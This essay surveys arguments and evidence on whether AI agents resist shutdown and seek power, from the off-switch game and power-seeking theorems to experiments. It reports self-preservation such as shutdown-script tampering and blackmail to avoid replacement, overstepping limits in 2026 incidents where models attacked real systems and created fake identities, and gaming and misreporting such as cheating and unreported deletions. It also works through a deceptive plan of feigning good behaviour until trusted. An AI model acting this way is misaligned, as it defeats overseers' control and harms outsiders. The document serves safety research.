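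Finally, another term in the cost could outweigh the benefit of staying on. In the example, a penalty of more than 144,300 units for disabling the switch would make the agent leave it alone. The agent could still copy itself to another computer or talk the designers out of using the switch, unless the penalty covered those actions too. Uncertainty about its objective could also give the agent a reason to allow shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes a robot that gains from allowing shutdown because it is unsure what a fairly rational human wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human makes mistakes, such uncertainty is necessary but not always sufficient for the robot to allow shutdown.

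Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests that an agent certain of its objective has a reason to disempower other people and organisations, because they will often act against any very specific objective. He conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always disempower others, while uncertain ones will disempower only agents that probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He supports this by comparison with totalitarian politics, which often rested on moral certainty, but he doesn't prove either conjecture.

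### Why trial and error stops working

Developers don't usually get an objective right the first time. In his 2025 essay, a reply to the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, Byrnes describes "the usual agent debugging loop". Developers train an agent and see what it does. If they don't like the result, they turn it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. In the game *Coast Runners*, for example, a boat collected points by spinning in circles instead of following the race course. Its programmers could add rewards for passing points along the course, and the agent steering the boat couldn't resist the change because it has no information about them.

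Byrnes expects this method to work for quite a while and then fail catastrophically. An agent that is good enough at planning in the real world will treat the programmers' intervention as another thing that could go wrong and plan for it, which he compares to packing a lunch because the cafeteria might be closed. If the agent expects people to turn it off or edit it once they see what it is trying to do, a robust plan may involve hiding its intentions until it has gathered resources and copied itself somewhere they can't reach.

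The 1,000 people show how much an agent might gain by waiting. Suppose that it prefers universal sedation to the medicine, and that if its designers catch it trying to sedate people they shut it down, which leaves total pain over 50 years at 500,000. If sedation succeeds after year 1, the total is 14,900. Alternatively, the agent can make the medicine as intended until the end of year 10, by which time the designers trust it completely, and then sedate everyone without any chance of failure. That costs

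$$50{,}000 + 30{,}000 + 4{,}000 = 84{,}000$$

units, for the five years before the medicine, the five years with it, and the forty years of sedation. Waiting is better unless an immediate attempt has at least an 86% chance of success. In the meantime, the designers see ten years of excellent medical research, which is also what they would see from an agent that never intended to do anything else.

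There might be warnings before agents reach that level of skill, because a less capable agent could try to conceal a dangerous plan and do it badly. Byrnes fears that developers would train away the visible behaviour, assume they had solved the problem and carry on. That outcome depends partly on the developers, who could instead use the failed attempt to study the problem while mistakes still do little harm.

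A correction can also come too late to help. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its reward was wrong. Changing the reward afterwards doesn't repair the equipment. People drove cars for a long time before adding seat belts, and many died as a result, but Turner argues that nobody can learn from an accident that causes human extinction. He also argues that a dangerous AI smarter than any human would anticipate our attempt to turn it off and prepare for it. This is persuasive for the superhuman planner he assumes, but weaker agents may prepare badly or not at all.

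### The 2019 debate

LeCun had rejected this argument before he published his architecture. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argue that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Humans descend from often violent primates in which intelligence helped individuals gain status and reproduce. Orangutans are also intelligent, but they live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador argue that AI systems have no survival instinct because they never went through natural selection, and that their intelligence can serve whatever goals we give them.

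*The Selfish Machine* reports that critics find it falsely reassuring to say that AI did not evolve, because self-preservation helps with almost any goal. Russell made this reply to LeCun and Zador in an online discussion, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. His coffee robot has no hatred, desire for power or built-in survival instinct, yet it still switches off the human. The argument that designers would never include such emotions therefore does not address the problem.

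Zador doubted that attacking people would be the best plan outside Russell's toy model, because they might retaliate or build robots solely to protect humans from other robots. If the coffee robot were too powerful for either to threaten, it could just as well put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. Zador's objection makes killing seem less likely, but it doesn't remove the motive for resisting shutdown.

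LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people are clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He compared such machines to cars without brakes, which would kill people but which nobody builds. He also argued that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee.

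That is right for a task with a clear end. Even then, Bostrom worries that the agent can never be certain it has finished, but Eckersley considers this problem easy to avoid, for instance by rounding off the estimated probability of success or adding a small penalty for each further action. Minimising human pain has no clear end, because there will be more pain tomorrow, so an agent with that goal always has a reason to keep running.

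LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than hardwired ones, again citing the orangutans. This may be true of animals, but the planner he later proposed would value a step such as disabling the switch by exactly how much it predicts the step will reduce its cost.

Much of the remaining argument was about whether people would notice a bad objective in time. When another participant, Francesca Rossi, asked why anyone would build machines that weren't aligned with our values, Russell answered that people do it all the time, because the standard method in AI is to set an objective and optimise it. His example was social media companies, which had optimised for clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had also dropped time spent in the app as a criterion, which he saw as the normal process of correction. Russell thought this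 proved his point, since a system that reached billions of people had been given the wrong objective. He also denied LeCun's claim that existential threats have to be designed on purpose. In his view, fossil fuel companies pursued profit so effectively that they outwitted the rest of humanity on climate change, though nobody had created them to be a threat.

LeCun expected that, if all else failed, people could physically attack a rogue machine or build a second AI specialised in neutralising it. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who moderated much of the exchange, inferred from Russell's remarks that the second machine could also be misaligned, and would be armed. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not take that risk with human survival. He thought a solution was reasonable to expect but not certain, and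 worried that more powerful systems would leave less time to respond to mistakes.

By the end, LeCun had listed several points he thought they might agree on, including that no one can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update an objective whenever bad effects appear. He also thought machines were easier to correct than humans because we can modify their objectives directly. This is hard to reconcile with the immutable intrinsic cost in his 2022 architecture. Even if the design allowed updates, an agent that expected an update to raise its cost, as measured by its current objective, would have a reason to prevent it.

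In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, often agreed with Russell and Bengio but thought the discussion could confuse a newcomer. Russell had a model in which disabling the human was the best policy, while Zador believed such situations were extremely rare. Turner objected that the debaters never settled on an environment and a range of possible objectives and then asked how likely it was that seeking power would be optimal.

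## What do the theorems about power-seeking prove?

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made the kind of calculation that Turner found missing from the 2019 debate, for a whole class of simplified environments. They proved that in many environments where people can shut an agent down, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. The philosophers who have criticised this work mostly accept the mathematics but dispute what it implies about machines that people might build.

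### A robot with an off switch and three rooms

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. The agent is always in one of a finite number of states, and each action takes it to a next state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how patient the agent is, because a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as the same reward now. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that achieves the highest possible total discounted reward.

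Suppose a robot in a hallway can either press its own off switch and stay off forever, or walk to a landing with doors to a kitchen, a workshop and a garden. Each door locks permanently behind the robot. We know nothing about the robot's objective, so we draw the reward for each state at random between 0 and 1. This includes the off state, whose reward the robot keeps collecting for as long as it stays off.

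A very patient robot cares almost entirely about where it ends up. There are four end states, each equally likely to have the highest reward, and only one of them is being off. For three quarters of the random reward functions, the robot therefore leaves the switch alone. A robot that cares only about the next step compares the off state with the landing, and its chance of staying on is 50%. In between, the chance is

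$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma}{4}$$

which is 62.5% for γ = 0.5 and 72.5% for γ = 0.9. The number of rooms matters too. With one room, even the most patient robot presses the switch half the time, while with 99 rooms it presses it once in a hundred.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state s is

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\right]$$

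where R is a reward function, V* is the discounted total that an optimal agent with that reward function gets when it starts in s, and 𝔼 is the average over the random reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change the state it is already in. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, which would otherwise grow without limit as the agent became more patient.

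The off state has a power of 1/2, since the robot has to accept whatever reward that state has. The landing has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random numbers. The share of reward functions that favour staying on is also 3/4, but the two numbers match only because the rewards are uniformly random. An action counts as power-seeking if it leads to states with more power than the alternative does. The definition doesn't mention people, so a robot alone on an island with plenty of resources could have a lot of power without having taken any from anyone.

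The optimal route also does not always lead through the more powerful state. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The second route is still optimal for two thirds of the random reward functions, because the first is usually a detour.

### The symmetry argument

The proof does not depend on uniform random numbers. Any four different rewards, say 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The off state gets the 10 in six of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18.

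In the general argument, swapping the rewards of the off state and the kitchen turns every reward function that makes being off the best end state into one that makes the kitchen best. Different functions stay different after the swap, so at least as many functions make staying on best as make shutdown best. The same reasoning applies whenever the futures open after one action contain a copy of those open after another, once we relabel the states. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which every rearrangement of the rewards has one ballot, and "most" means that the option with more futures gets at least as many votes as the other.

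The result about shutdown covers agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Such an agent tends not to end up in any particular state forever. It may pass through most states on its way elsewhere, but it can't leave shutdown, so it tends to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions would have the player avoid the ghosts, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's real score.

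The theorems assume that the agent sees the full state of its environment, that it acts optimally, and that the environment has the necessary symmetry, which irregular randomness can break. Turner and colleagues point out that real tasks often violate these assumptions and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They only conjecture that optimal agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, whereas the theorems give every rearrangement of a reward function equal weight.

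### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They ask only whether changing a setting, such as the agent's utility function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose that for each setting that leads the agent to shut down, we can find n rearranged settings that keep it on, and that no two shutdown settings share any of these. Then at least n times as many settings favour staying on as favour shutdown. The robot has three rooms whose values we can swap with the off state's, so the ratio is at least three to one, and at least three quarters of the settings favour staying on, as before. The theorem is less alarming for being so general, because it also covers an agent that picks its end state at random, which will stay on three times in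 four without trying to.

An agent may also have learned a goal that differs from the reward function its developers used. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramár (2023) consider all the goals that fit the rewards the agent received in training, then place the agent in a new situation where it can avoid shutdown. The training rewards don't determine the value of shutdown in that situation, so we can swap it with the value of another new state, one the agent can visit repeatedly, and the resulting goal still fits those rewards. A patient agent gains more from a reward it can collect repeatedly than from one it collects once, so the swap turns a goal that would lead the agent to choose shutdown into one that would lead it to avoid shutdown. This makes the theory more relevant to real systems, but the result applies only if the learned goal is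 fairly typical of the goals that fit the training rewards. Training may favour some of these goals over others, and developers who included shutdown in training would leave less room for the swap.

In May 2023, Turner added a note to his earlier post about the theory, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. Rewards change a network during training, but the trained network need not try to maximise them. This is a serious problem for applying the theorems to most trained agents, but it matters less for LeCun's planner, which does minimise its cost. The main difficulty for the planner is that the theorems are about most reward functions, and its cost function may not be one of them.

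### Useful, pursued, or pursued to catastrophe

Bostrom's version of instrumental convergence is that certain means would help with most goals, so intelligent agents will probably pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow replies that a billion dollars would help with many of Gallow's goals, but Gallow is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because the money would not be worth the effort and the attempt would probably fail.

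Thorstad separates the same two claims and adds a third, that agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. An argument for catastrophe needs this third claim. Money would be useful to Thorstad, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The theorems go beyond the first claim, since an optimal policy already takes every cost in the reward function into account. But they show agents pursuing survival and open options, and Thorstad notes that an agent could seek these to be in the best position to save the whales.

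Even the second claim may be weak. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws its desires at random, so that every way the world might go has the same expected value to Sia. Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two single acts. This follows from another symmetry. If we move every value to the other side of the average, keeping it the same distance away, Sia's preference reverses.

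This result is compatible with the robot's three-to-one preference for staying on. The robot has four complete plans: switching off, or ending up in one of three rooms. Given any two of these plans, it is equally likely to prefer either, but three of the four begin with leaving the switch alone. Gallow accepts this as a real bias towards choices that lead to further choices. If Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for one of nine other prizes on later days, it will wait about nine times in ten.

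However, a bias towards further choices can lead Sia to risk its survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Most of its possible plans begin with roulette, so if its desires are random, Sia is much more likely to play. Gallow also doubts that killing off humanity would leave Sia with more choices, because other agents tend to force us to make decisions.

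Gallow finds two other biases. Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, because a gamble's value is an average over many results and so is seldom the highest available. It's unclear whether this favours gaining resources or technology, since either could make the future less predictable. Sia also tends to keep its present desires. Suppose it will soon choose between two prizes, a and b, and could first change its desires so that it was certain to pick a. It could then keep its desires and get a, keep them and get b, or change them and get a. Sia keeps its desires if it values either of the first two futures most. If we draw the values of all three from the same distribution, this happens two times in three.

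*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a paper accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because changing a goal does not in itself violate any requirement of rationality. Even if this is right, LeCun's planner would still use its current cost function to evaluate a change to its goals.

An act can also be unlikely even when an agent is biased towards it. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but Gallow points out that they still probably won't say 500,000,000. Likewise, Sia could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening and still be unlikely to do either.

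### What the vote counts

Thorstad's most effective objection is that the theorems' results depend on how many harmless states the model includes. He imagines designers replacing the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. Suppose the robot's Dreamland has nine states. A patient robot then has twelve end states to choose from, nine of them in Dreamland, so it goes there under three quarters of the random reward functions. This reverses the original result, even though the only change is in what the robot does after it leaves the world alone.

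This result implies that designers could solve the shutdown problem by telling their agents about Dreamland. More plausibly, a sophisticated agent would regard nine ways of counting sheep as much the same. But then we can't treat shutdown as one option against three just because a model represents it as one state. A defender of the theorems could answer that avoiding shutdown really does leave open more outcomes that an agent might value differently. That seems true for many objectives, but it is a claim about what agents are likely to value, and counting options was supposed to make such claims unnecessary.

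Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about an actual agent by rearranging its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, then 18 of the 24 ways to rearrange these numbers give a crime the highest value. This doesn't make him any more dangerous, because he acts on the values he has and could not easily have ended up with the others. He expects a superintelligent agent with decent training and some capacity for moral learning to be similarly safe. That may be true of language models, but the argument doesn't apply to a planner with a hand-written cost.

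### When an agent's options cannot be ranked by power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) tries to state what is right about instrumental convergence without assuming discounted rewards or a particular kind of environment. Its agents move through finite decision trees made of choices, chance events and final outcomes. A strategy for a tree determines a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. An option gives an agent more power if it leaves a wider range of lotteries within reach.

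A "random agent" in this framework maximises expected utility and breaks ties at random. Its utilities come from a probability distribution that treats all outcomes alike, excludes no range of possible utility functions, and gives zero probability to indifference between all outcomes. Power is a weakly convergent goal if, between two options, every such agent is at least as likely to choose the one with more power as the other. It is strictly convergent if every such agent is more likely to choose the option with more power, and absolutely convergent if every such agent chooses that option with probability 1. Tarsney proves a result for each of four definitions of "more power".

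| Option A gives more power than option B if | A random agent's choice |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others | More likely A than B |
| Every lottery B offers lies strictly inside A's range | A, with probability 1 |
| A meets the first condition after we relabel the outcomes | At least as likely A as B |
| A meets the second condition after we relabel the outcomes | More likely A than B |

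"Strictly inside" means that an agent with option A could start from any of B's lotteries and shift the probabilities slightly in any direction. A general increase in money or computing power might come close to this. An agent would also accept some risk of something worse to get such an option, if the risk were small enough.

Survival roughly fits the first row. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and if a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, it has every option that a destroyed agent has. Gallow would presumably object that sitting idle and being dead are different outcomes, which Sia might value differently. Tarsney's assumption fits better for an agent that cares only about human pain, because such an agent values two futures with the same amount of pain equally, whether or not it is still running.

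Real options rarely fit the table, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power could be a convergent goal in this sense. His proof uses the decision tree below, shown with four outcomes. The agent first chooses between a veto and a boost, then chooses which outcome to apply it to. The last two columns give the highest expected utility for an agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, and for an agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0.

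| First choice | Second choice | Resulting lottery | Easy to please | Hard to please |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Which outcome to rule out | 1/3 for each of the others | 1 | 1/3 |
| Boost | Which outcome to favour | 1/2 for that outcome, 1/6 for each of the others | 5/6 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please would choose the veto, so that it can rule out the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please would choose the boost. If we know nothing about which outcomes an agent likes, it could be either kind. So we can't say which option random agents would tend to choose, or which option gives more power, until we know something about their goals.

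The difficulty largely disappears for an agent that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other option can be better for any expected-utility maximiser, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining such power, unless the alternative is already very good or the attempt has serious downsides for the agent. It may predict little in a world where many agents check one another and even the strongest can't hope to dominate.

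Tarsney does not argue that the goals of real AI agents will resemble random ones. He also leaves open whether gaining power means taking it from others. If several friends ordering a pizza would each go along with whatever anyone suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. People have reason to compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

### A cost that somebody chose

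For any single reward function, Turner and colleagues' theorems prove only that most rearrangements of its values favour keeping options open. They don't establish whether the original function does. A cost on human pain is not a random draw from its rearrangements, since one of those might swap the scores of a picnic and a burns ward and would then no longer be a pain cost.

We have to calculate whether a pain cost favours switching off, because the answer depends on how the robot's actions affect people. If someone in the kitchen has a hand trapped under a box that only the robot can lift, going to the kitchen has a lower pain cost than switching off. If everyone is comfortable whatever the robot does, all four end states cost 0 and the cost function doesn't favour any of them. If the robot's motor gives people headaches, switching off has the lowest cost. The cost function is the same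 in all three cases, and adding more rooms doesn't change the results.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For a planner, a step promotes its goal if it lowers the predicted total cost. Ignoring what it takes to gain control over people, the value of that control is the cost of the best plan they would allow, minus the cost of the best plan the agent could carry out if nobody could stop it. This value can't be negative, since an agent in control can still do what people would have allowed, but it can be zero.

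If 50 of the 1,000 people in the earlier 50-year plan refuse the medicine, total pain rises from 320,000 to 329,000 units, because each refusal leaves 180 units unrelieved.

| Cost | Best plan people would allow | Best plan under the agent's control | Value of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the pain the agent causes | Do nothing: 0 | Do nothing: 0 | 0 |
| Total pain, with penalties that make the medicine the best plan | Voluntary medicine: 329,000 | Compulsory medicine: 320,000 | 9,000 |
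| Total pain | Voluntary medicine: 329,000 | Painless killing: 10,000 | 319,000 |

In the second row, the agent might leave the 50 people alone. If forcing them to take the medicine frightened everybody, and the fear added a quarter of a unit of pain per person each year for 45 years, the total would rise by 11,250 units, more than the 9,000 the agent could gain. If it could trick them into taking the medicine without upsetting anyone, that gain would be reason enough to do it. In the third row, even considerable distress would hardly matter.

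*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) generalizes the point behind the second row, arguing that even a correct welfare goal rules out destroying people but not ways of reducing their control. The argument assumes that the agent treats its goal as settled and places no value on being corrected. An agent would have a reason to listen to the 50 people if it thought they might know something about the medicine that it didn't.

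The case against a pain cost therefore needs premises that no power-seeking theorem proves. Some plan that people would block must score better under the cost than every plan they would permit. This is easy to show when the cost is total pain, since killing people and sedating them both qualify, but a better cost would need a new argument. The other premises are much the same as for resisting shutdown. The agent must be able to find the plan and carry it out at an acceptable risk, and its design must not otherwise rule the plan out.

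Thorstad's third claim, about catastrophe, requires the agent to have a reason to extend its control to everybody. Minimizing the sum of everyone's pain gives it one, because each additional person it controls lowers the total by about 319 units. The planner in the third row has no other values, such as those that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank, so it would leave people in control only if taking control were too difficult or caused too much pain.

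## Have real systems behaved this way?

No one seems to have built a capable planner that minimises human pain, so the evidence comes from systems that resemble it in some ways. Agents that learn by reinforcement or search pursue an objective written in code, as LeCun's agent would, but most act in simple games. Robots that plan with a learned world model come close to his architecture but can do very little so far. Large language models used as agents are much more capable, but they are first trained to imitate people, which may make them less ruthless than a planner with the same skills.

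### A boat, a board game and some tomatoes

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not want. In a well-known case from 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, which gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats, and scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

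In another case, a graduate student used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the programs that score best, to produce a program that would win at five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. The resulting program won by default by placing its moves so far away that the opposing program crashed.

The closest example to a pain sensor is a small grid world that researchers at DeepMind built in 2017. In it, an agent earns reward for each tomato plant that looks watered. While the agent stands on one particular square, every plant looks watered to it, including the dry ones. Agents trained with standard learning algorithms went to that square instead of watering the plants. The household robot could do much the same by turning its camera away from the person under the box.

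All three agents did well on their objectives. These cases don't show how common such failures are, because people collect the amusing ones and forget the agents that learned to race as intended, and because the DeepMind researchers put the bucket there to test whether an agent would use it.

### Robots that plan with a learned world model

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, is one of the closest things to LeCun's design to have run on a real robot. Its world model learned from more than a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. A person sets the task by supplying a picture of the desired result, and the planner looks for the actions a that minimise

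$$\left\| \hat{z}(a) - z_{\text{goal}} \right\|_1$$

Here ẑ(a) is the model's prediction of how it will represent the scene after those actions, and z_goal is its representation of the picture. Both are lists of numbers, and the bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between them.

Robot arms controlled this way picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts, in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. That is a good result for a robot in a new place, but people had to provide pictures of the intermediate steps for longer tasks, so these systems are not capable of planning anything as complex as sedating everyone.

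When a planner's goal is a picture, a plan that knocks over a glass just outside the frame scores as well as one that leaves it standing. In 2026 work on value-guided planning with JEPA models, the internal representation was trained so that distance to the goal better reflects how hard the goal is to reach. This helps a planner reach the goal, but it doesn't change what the goal leaves out.

No published planner appears to include LeCun's social drives. LeCun has since left Meta. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that his new company, AMI, is building world models meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does.

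There is better evidence that agents can exploit errors in a learned model. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs entirely inside a learned model of the video game *Doom*. The agent found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from shooting. In one version, it survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's predictions more random, these tricks became unreliable, and the agent survived for 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game.

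Their agent learned a policy and did not search for a plan at each step, but planners have a similar weakness. Parthasarathy, LeCun and colleagues (2025) pointed out that adjusting a sequence of actions to lower its predicted cost can lead a world model into situations unlike its training data, where its predictions are unreliable. They improved planning by training the model on such situations.

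An error in the world model usually makes an agent fail because the real world does not match its prediction, as when the *Doom* agent got hit by fireballs. If the model is accurate but the cost function is wrong, the plan works and the agent brings about something nobody wanted. Today's robots have mostly world-model errors. As their models improve, errors in the cost function should become more important.

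### Experiments on shutdown

LLM agents, language models that use tools to carry out tasks, can already understand what an off switch does. In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research gave several of them a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model requested its next problem. The model could read and change the shutdown program.

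In early runs, the instructions told the models to allow the shutdown, but OpenAI's o3 interfered with it in 7 of 100 runs, codex-mini in 12 and o4-mini in one. The team later tested 13 models with many wordings of the instructions, and in the worst case a model interfered 97% of the time. The rates depended strongly on how clearly the instructions said that shutdown was allowed.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind doubted that the models were trying to preserve themselves. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning from the same test and concluded that it was trying to finish the maths problems, which it treated as its main task. When they told Gemini, o3 and o4-mini that allowing shutdown took priority, all three stopped interfering. The models also always shut themselves down when simply asked to. Palisade later found that clearer instructions greatly reduced the interference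 but did not end it in every model.

This objection works against stories about machines that fear death, but it is weak against instrumental convergence, which predicts that a system will resist shutdown just to finish its task, as in the coffee robot example. It is more reassuring that one extra sentence in the instructions usually solved the problem, though a sentence would not change the cost function of a planner like LeCun's.

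Also in 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested 16 models as email assistants at a fictional firm. The assistant learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In a variation, the researchers asked Claude to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

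The emails left the model few other ways to stay in place, so these rates don't predict how it would behave in ordinary office work. In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, criticised this kind of research more broadly. They compared it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes, in which researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes, used too few controls and were too quick to see human motives in the animals. This criticism applies less to the maths experiment than to the blackmail one, because the researchers could vary a single sentence and count the results.

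### Cheating at ordinary tasks

Specification gaming occurs in LLM agents as well as game-playing agents. UK AISI set five models security exercises with clear rules and an intended solution, and The Decoder reports that all five tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When researchers asked the models about their behavior afterward, they said it was wrong less than half the time, although UK AISI thinks some models may have misunderstood the rules.

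The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, technically reaching a goal while defeating its purpose, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

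OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These rates differ too much for cheating to be a fixed property of language models, and developers evidently have a lot of influence over it. But even at a rate of 0.8%, a company that gives an agent a thousand such tasks a day would expect it to cheat on about eight of them.

### The security tests of 2026

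In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their agents had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, covers four such incidents involving Claude models. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret piece of data, the "flag", from a fictional target. The instructions did not say which systems the model was allowed to attack. They said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

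Claude Mythos 5 was the most persistent. It set out to publish a malicious software package, which required an account. Registering took an email address, which in turn required a phone number, so the model tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found another way to register. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

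The other three incidents differed from one another. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, partly because it shared a name with the fictional company. An internal research model concluded that it was inside a copy of the entire internet and stopped when it found this was false. In most reruns it carried on, so its stopping may have been luck. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

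In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated. By September it had changed its mind, mainly because of experiments on Mythos 5 in which researchers restarted the model partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier history were much more likely to read it as real. Anthropic calls the two faults "biased reasoning" and "recklessness".

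In a separate incident at UK AISI, the same model, Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, as described in its *Incident Report*. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". The maintainer didn't accept the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

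Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated this situation in a simulation. Models on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary of the work so far, and the researchers edited that summary to include as many as 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually answered, when questioned separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack stopped it in all but 3 of 25 runs.

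Mythos 5 gave the right answer about the maintainer and then acted against it, which is a much larger gap between talk and behaviour than Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o could have revealed. It also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. It often noted that the project seemed to use AI coding tools, though many human programmers use them too, and it sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a fake environment, though the model came out in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 such errors, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue.

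They then ran eight models through 100 new simulated exercises to see whether the incident was a one-off.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it wrote down when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the rules |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the rules |
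| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the rules |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the rules |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the rules |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

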